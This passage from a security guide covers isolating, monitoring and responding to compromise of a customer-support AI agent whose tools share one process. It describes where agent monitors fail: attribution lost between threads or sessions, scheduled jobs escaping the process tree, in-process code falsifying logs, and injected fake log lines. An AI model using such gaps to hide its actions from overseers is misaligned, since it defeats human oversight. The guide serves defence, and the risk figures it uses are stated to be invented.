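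Checking every Semgrep warning would take about 290 hours at five minutes each. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, and the rules that raised the most warnings produced no correct ones in the sample, so a team with little time should start with the narrow rules. The support company would also have to rewrite the rules for Python, which its agent is written in, because they cover JavaScript and TypeScript.

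ClawAudit is best at finding faults that follow a recognizable code pattern. Semgrep's standard rules found none of 15 advisories about symbolic links (files that point to other files), while the extended set found 13. ClawAudit did poorly on incomplete blocklists, finding 6 of 16 with Semgrep and 8 with CodeQL, because code with a missing entry looks the same as correct code.

Zhang and colleagues exclude resource exhaustion that appears only when the program runs, but they keep some advisories where the fault is visible in the code, such as a missing size check. An audit could therefore find that the PDF parser accepts files of any size, but not that six parses together exceed 4 GiB. Zhang and colleagues also exclude the integrity of audit logs. The company needs other tests for log integrity and for resource exhaustion at runtime.

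### Attributing an action to a tool

If an attacker gets in despite the tests, the company has to work out which tool was responsible, but it often can't when the tools share a process. The operating system records the process and user account behind each action, and remote services record the credential and network address. All of these are the same for the 12 tools.

More specialized monitoring only partly solves this problem. Several recent systems use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, to watch an agent from outside its code. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks each process that the agent starts and each file that those processes write. It also marks any unrelated process that later reads one of those files. But all threads in a process share one mark, so Agent-Warden can't distinguish between tools that run in the same process,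 even on different threads.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also captures the model's replies before encryption or after decryption. It links each reply to the agent's actions by the process tree, by matching text such as file names, and by a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. With 40 sessions in one process, several replies could fall within the same window, and the process tree wouldn't help separate them.

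A time window also misses delayed actions. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which an agent installs a scheduled job that later opens a connection to the attacker. The system's scheduler starts the job, so the job isn't a descendant of the agent's process. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request because it labels each exchange with the model and passes that label to the files, processes and connections that result.

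AgentLoupe attaches the label to the thread that sends the prompt. In a server that handles 40 sessions on one thread, a new prompt would probably replace the previous session's label, and that session's later actions would carry the wrong one. Bao and colleagues did not test such a server. They report two case studies and acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the labels are wrong.

Speed isn't the main obstacle to this kind of monitoring. The measured slowdown was 0.2 to 3.5% for Agent-Warden, 2.9% on average for AgentSight, and at most 8% for AgentLoupe, although each team tested only a few workloads.

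Logs that the agent writes itself are easier to set up, but hostile code in the process can falsify them. It can replace the logging function, omit its own calls or attribute them to another tool. If the agent's account can edit the log file, the code can change old entries too.

An attacker may be able to distort the logs without running code. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists attacker-controlled content that distorts logs among the risks of such agents. If the support agent logs messages as plain text, a customer could send a line break followed by a convincing fake entry. Storing each entry as a JSON object prevents this particular trick.

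### What to record outside the process

Once the tools run separately, several components outside them can keep useful records:

- The launcher records each call's identifier, session, tool, image version, start and end times, and reason for ending.
- The kernel or container platform records which programs started, which files they opened and which limits they reached.
- The proxy and name resolver record each destination, the amount of data and every refusal, by container.
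- The credential broker records the tool, the customer, the operation, the amount and its decision.

The launcher should be a separate service, because a compromised agent could falsify any records it keeps. All of these components should send their records to another machine, where the agent's account can't change or delete them.

Putting the same call identifier in every record lets an investigator follow one action from start to finish. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar chain, from the model call through the tool and system call to the decision, the resource and the audit entry. It also reports which required records are missing. For the support agent, if the broker records a refund with no matching tool request from the model, the refund tool's own code may have issued it.

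A monitor on the host records little of what happens inside gVisor or a microVM, because the sandbox's own kernel handles most of the tool's system calls. Captured model traffic contains customers' messages and usually the API key that authorizes each request, so the log store needs the same protection as other places that hold credentials.

The company should leave a few dummy credentials in place after the tests and raise an alarm if anyone uses one, since no legitimate code has a reason to use them. Reaching a process limit should also alert the security staff. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that crashes led to the discovery of the March LiteLLM malware. A process limit would have prevented those crashes, so without an alert it would also have removed the most obvious warning.

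### Responding to a compromise

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards agency's current guidance, lets organizations choose the sequence of steps that suits them. This order works for a compromised tool:

1. Contain the attack by cutting the tool's network connections and sending it no more calls. Pausing the process, not stopping it, keeps its memory available.
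2. Preserve evidence by copying the memory, the disk and the outside logs. Kubernetes can destroy the first two if it restarts the container automatically.
3. Revoke every credential that the tool could read.
4. Rebuild the tool from trusted code on a clean image.
5. Restore service gradually, starting with the tools that can do the least harm.

NIST says an incident policy should name who has the authority to disconnect or shut down systems. Containing a compromise of the shared process ends all 40 sessions, and an engineer on night duty may hesitate to do that without permission.

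Investigators can trigger the malware by accident. LiteLLM's notice about the March attack told users to check their version with `pip show litellm`. But pip is a Python program, so running it could have triggered the malicious `.pth` file, which ran whenever Python started. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) mentions only code that runs on import, so a reader who relied on it might have judged a tool safe because it never imports LiteLLM. LiteLLM's notice also gave a safer check, a `find` command that searches for the file without starting Python. It then told users to remove the file immediately and mentioned preserving evidence only afterwards, but it is better to copy the file first.

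Containment doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen key on another machine, so the company shouldn't wait for a slow disk copy to finish before revoking credentials. One person can preserve evidence while another revokes the credentials, starting with the payment key. Changing a database password often leaves existing connections open, so the company has to close those as well.

The new credentials should go only to the rebuilt containers. An attacker who is still inside the old agent could otherwise collect them, as may have happened in the Trivy compromise.

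Operators should rebuild even after deleting the malicious file, because the attacker may have left something else behind. The build should ignore cached image layers, which can contain the malicious package long after PyPI has removed it. LiteLLM published checksums for releases that it had audited against their source code, so users could verify what they installed. It advised pinning version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. The pin needs a review date, because it also blocks later security fixes.

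Before restoring a tool, the company should run the probe again. It should restore refunds last, with a low hourly limit. It should also watch for attempts to use the revoked keys, because they show that the attacker is still active.

If an attacker compromises the support agent's shared process, the company has to replace all 10 credentials and review everything done with them since the attack began. It also has to assume that the attacker read every conversation in the process, which may create a legal duty to notify customers.

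If the attacker compromises only `open_ticket`, which runs in its own container with its own ticketing key, the company replaces that key and reviews the tool's calls. If the broker holds the key, the tool never had it, so replacing it is an easy precaution, and the broker's log lists the calls to review. The review still matters because the warehouse agent reads tickets and may already have acted on a false one.

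### Migrating an existing deployment

A company that already runs its agent and tools in one process probably can't make all these changes at once, and published advice doesn't settle which to make first. NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory: limiting network traffic, blocking file writes outside the agent's workspace, and blocking changes to the agent's configuration. It recommends keeping secrets away from the agent but doesn't treat this as mandatory. However, this advice is mainly for coding agents, which run arbitrary code by design.

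*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts 543 suggestions from Reddit comments about OpenClaw into seven strategies, including isolation, monitoring and credential management. It shows what practitioners recommend but doesn't establish which measures work best.

The following order is therefore a judgement. It is based on the effort each step takes and on the support agent's invented risk figures.

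1. **Cap the losses.** Set spending limits with the providers that offer them, and make `issue_refund` check the customer and the amount. These changes take little time and limit the damage from a misled model, although hostile code in the process could bypass the refund check.
2. **Start recording connections from outside.** The company needs to know which destinations the agent uses before it can block the rest, and the records may reveal an attack that has already begun.
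3. **Block all other outgoing traffic.** This needs no changes to the tools and closes the easiest routes for sending stolen data out. The metadata service has to stay reachable for now because `save_attachment` uses it, so the company should narrow the cloud role to writing attachments.
4. **Move `read_attachment` into a sandbox with its own resource limits.** It is the riskiest tool and needs no credentials, which makes it relatively easy to move.
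5. **Move `issue_refund` and the payment key.** Expected credential exposures fall only from 1.99 to about 1.69 a year, but the yearly chance of losing the payment key falls from about 20% to 2%.
6. **Move `save_attachment`, then block the metadata service everywhere else.** Until this tool moves, any code in the shared process can obtain the cloud role.
7. **Move the other tools that need credentials.** A key can leave the shared process only after the last tool that uses it has moved, so it makes sense to move tools that share a key together.
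8. **Add the credential broker.** It comes last because it needs the most new code, and the earlier moves have already removed most of the excess access.

The company should run the probe after every step, because a forgotten copy of the `.env` file can leave a credential exposed even after it has been moved. The company should also replace each credential when moving it, since a key that was in the shared process for a year may already be in a log or a saved transcript.
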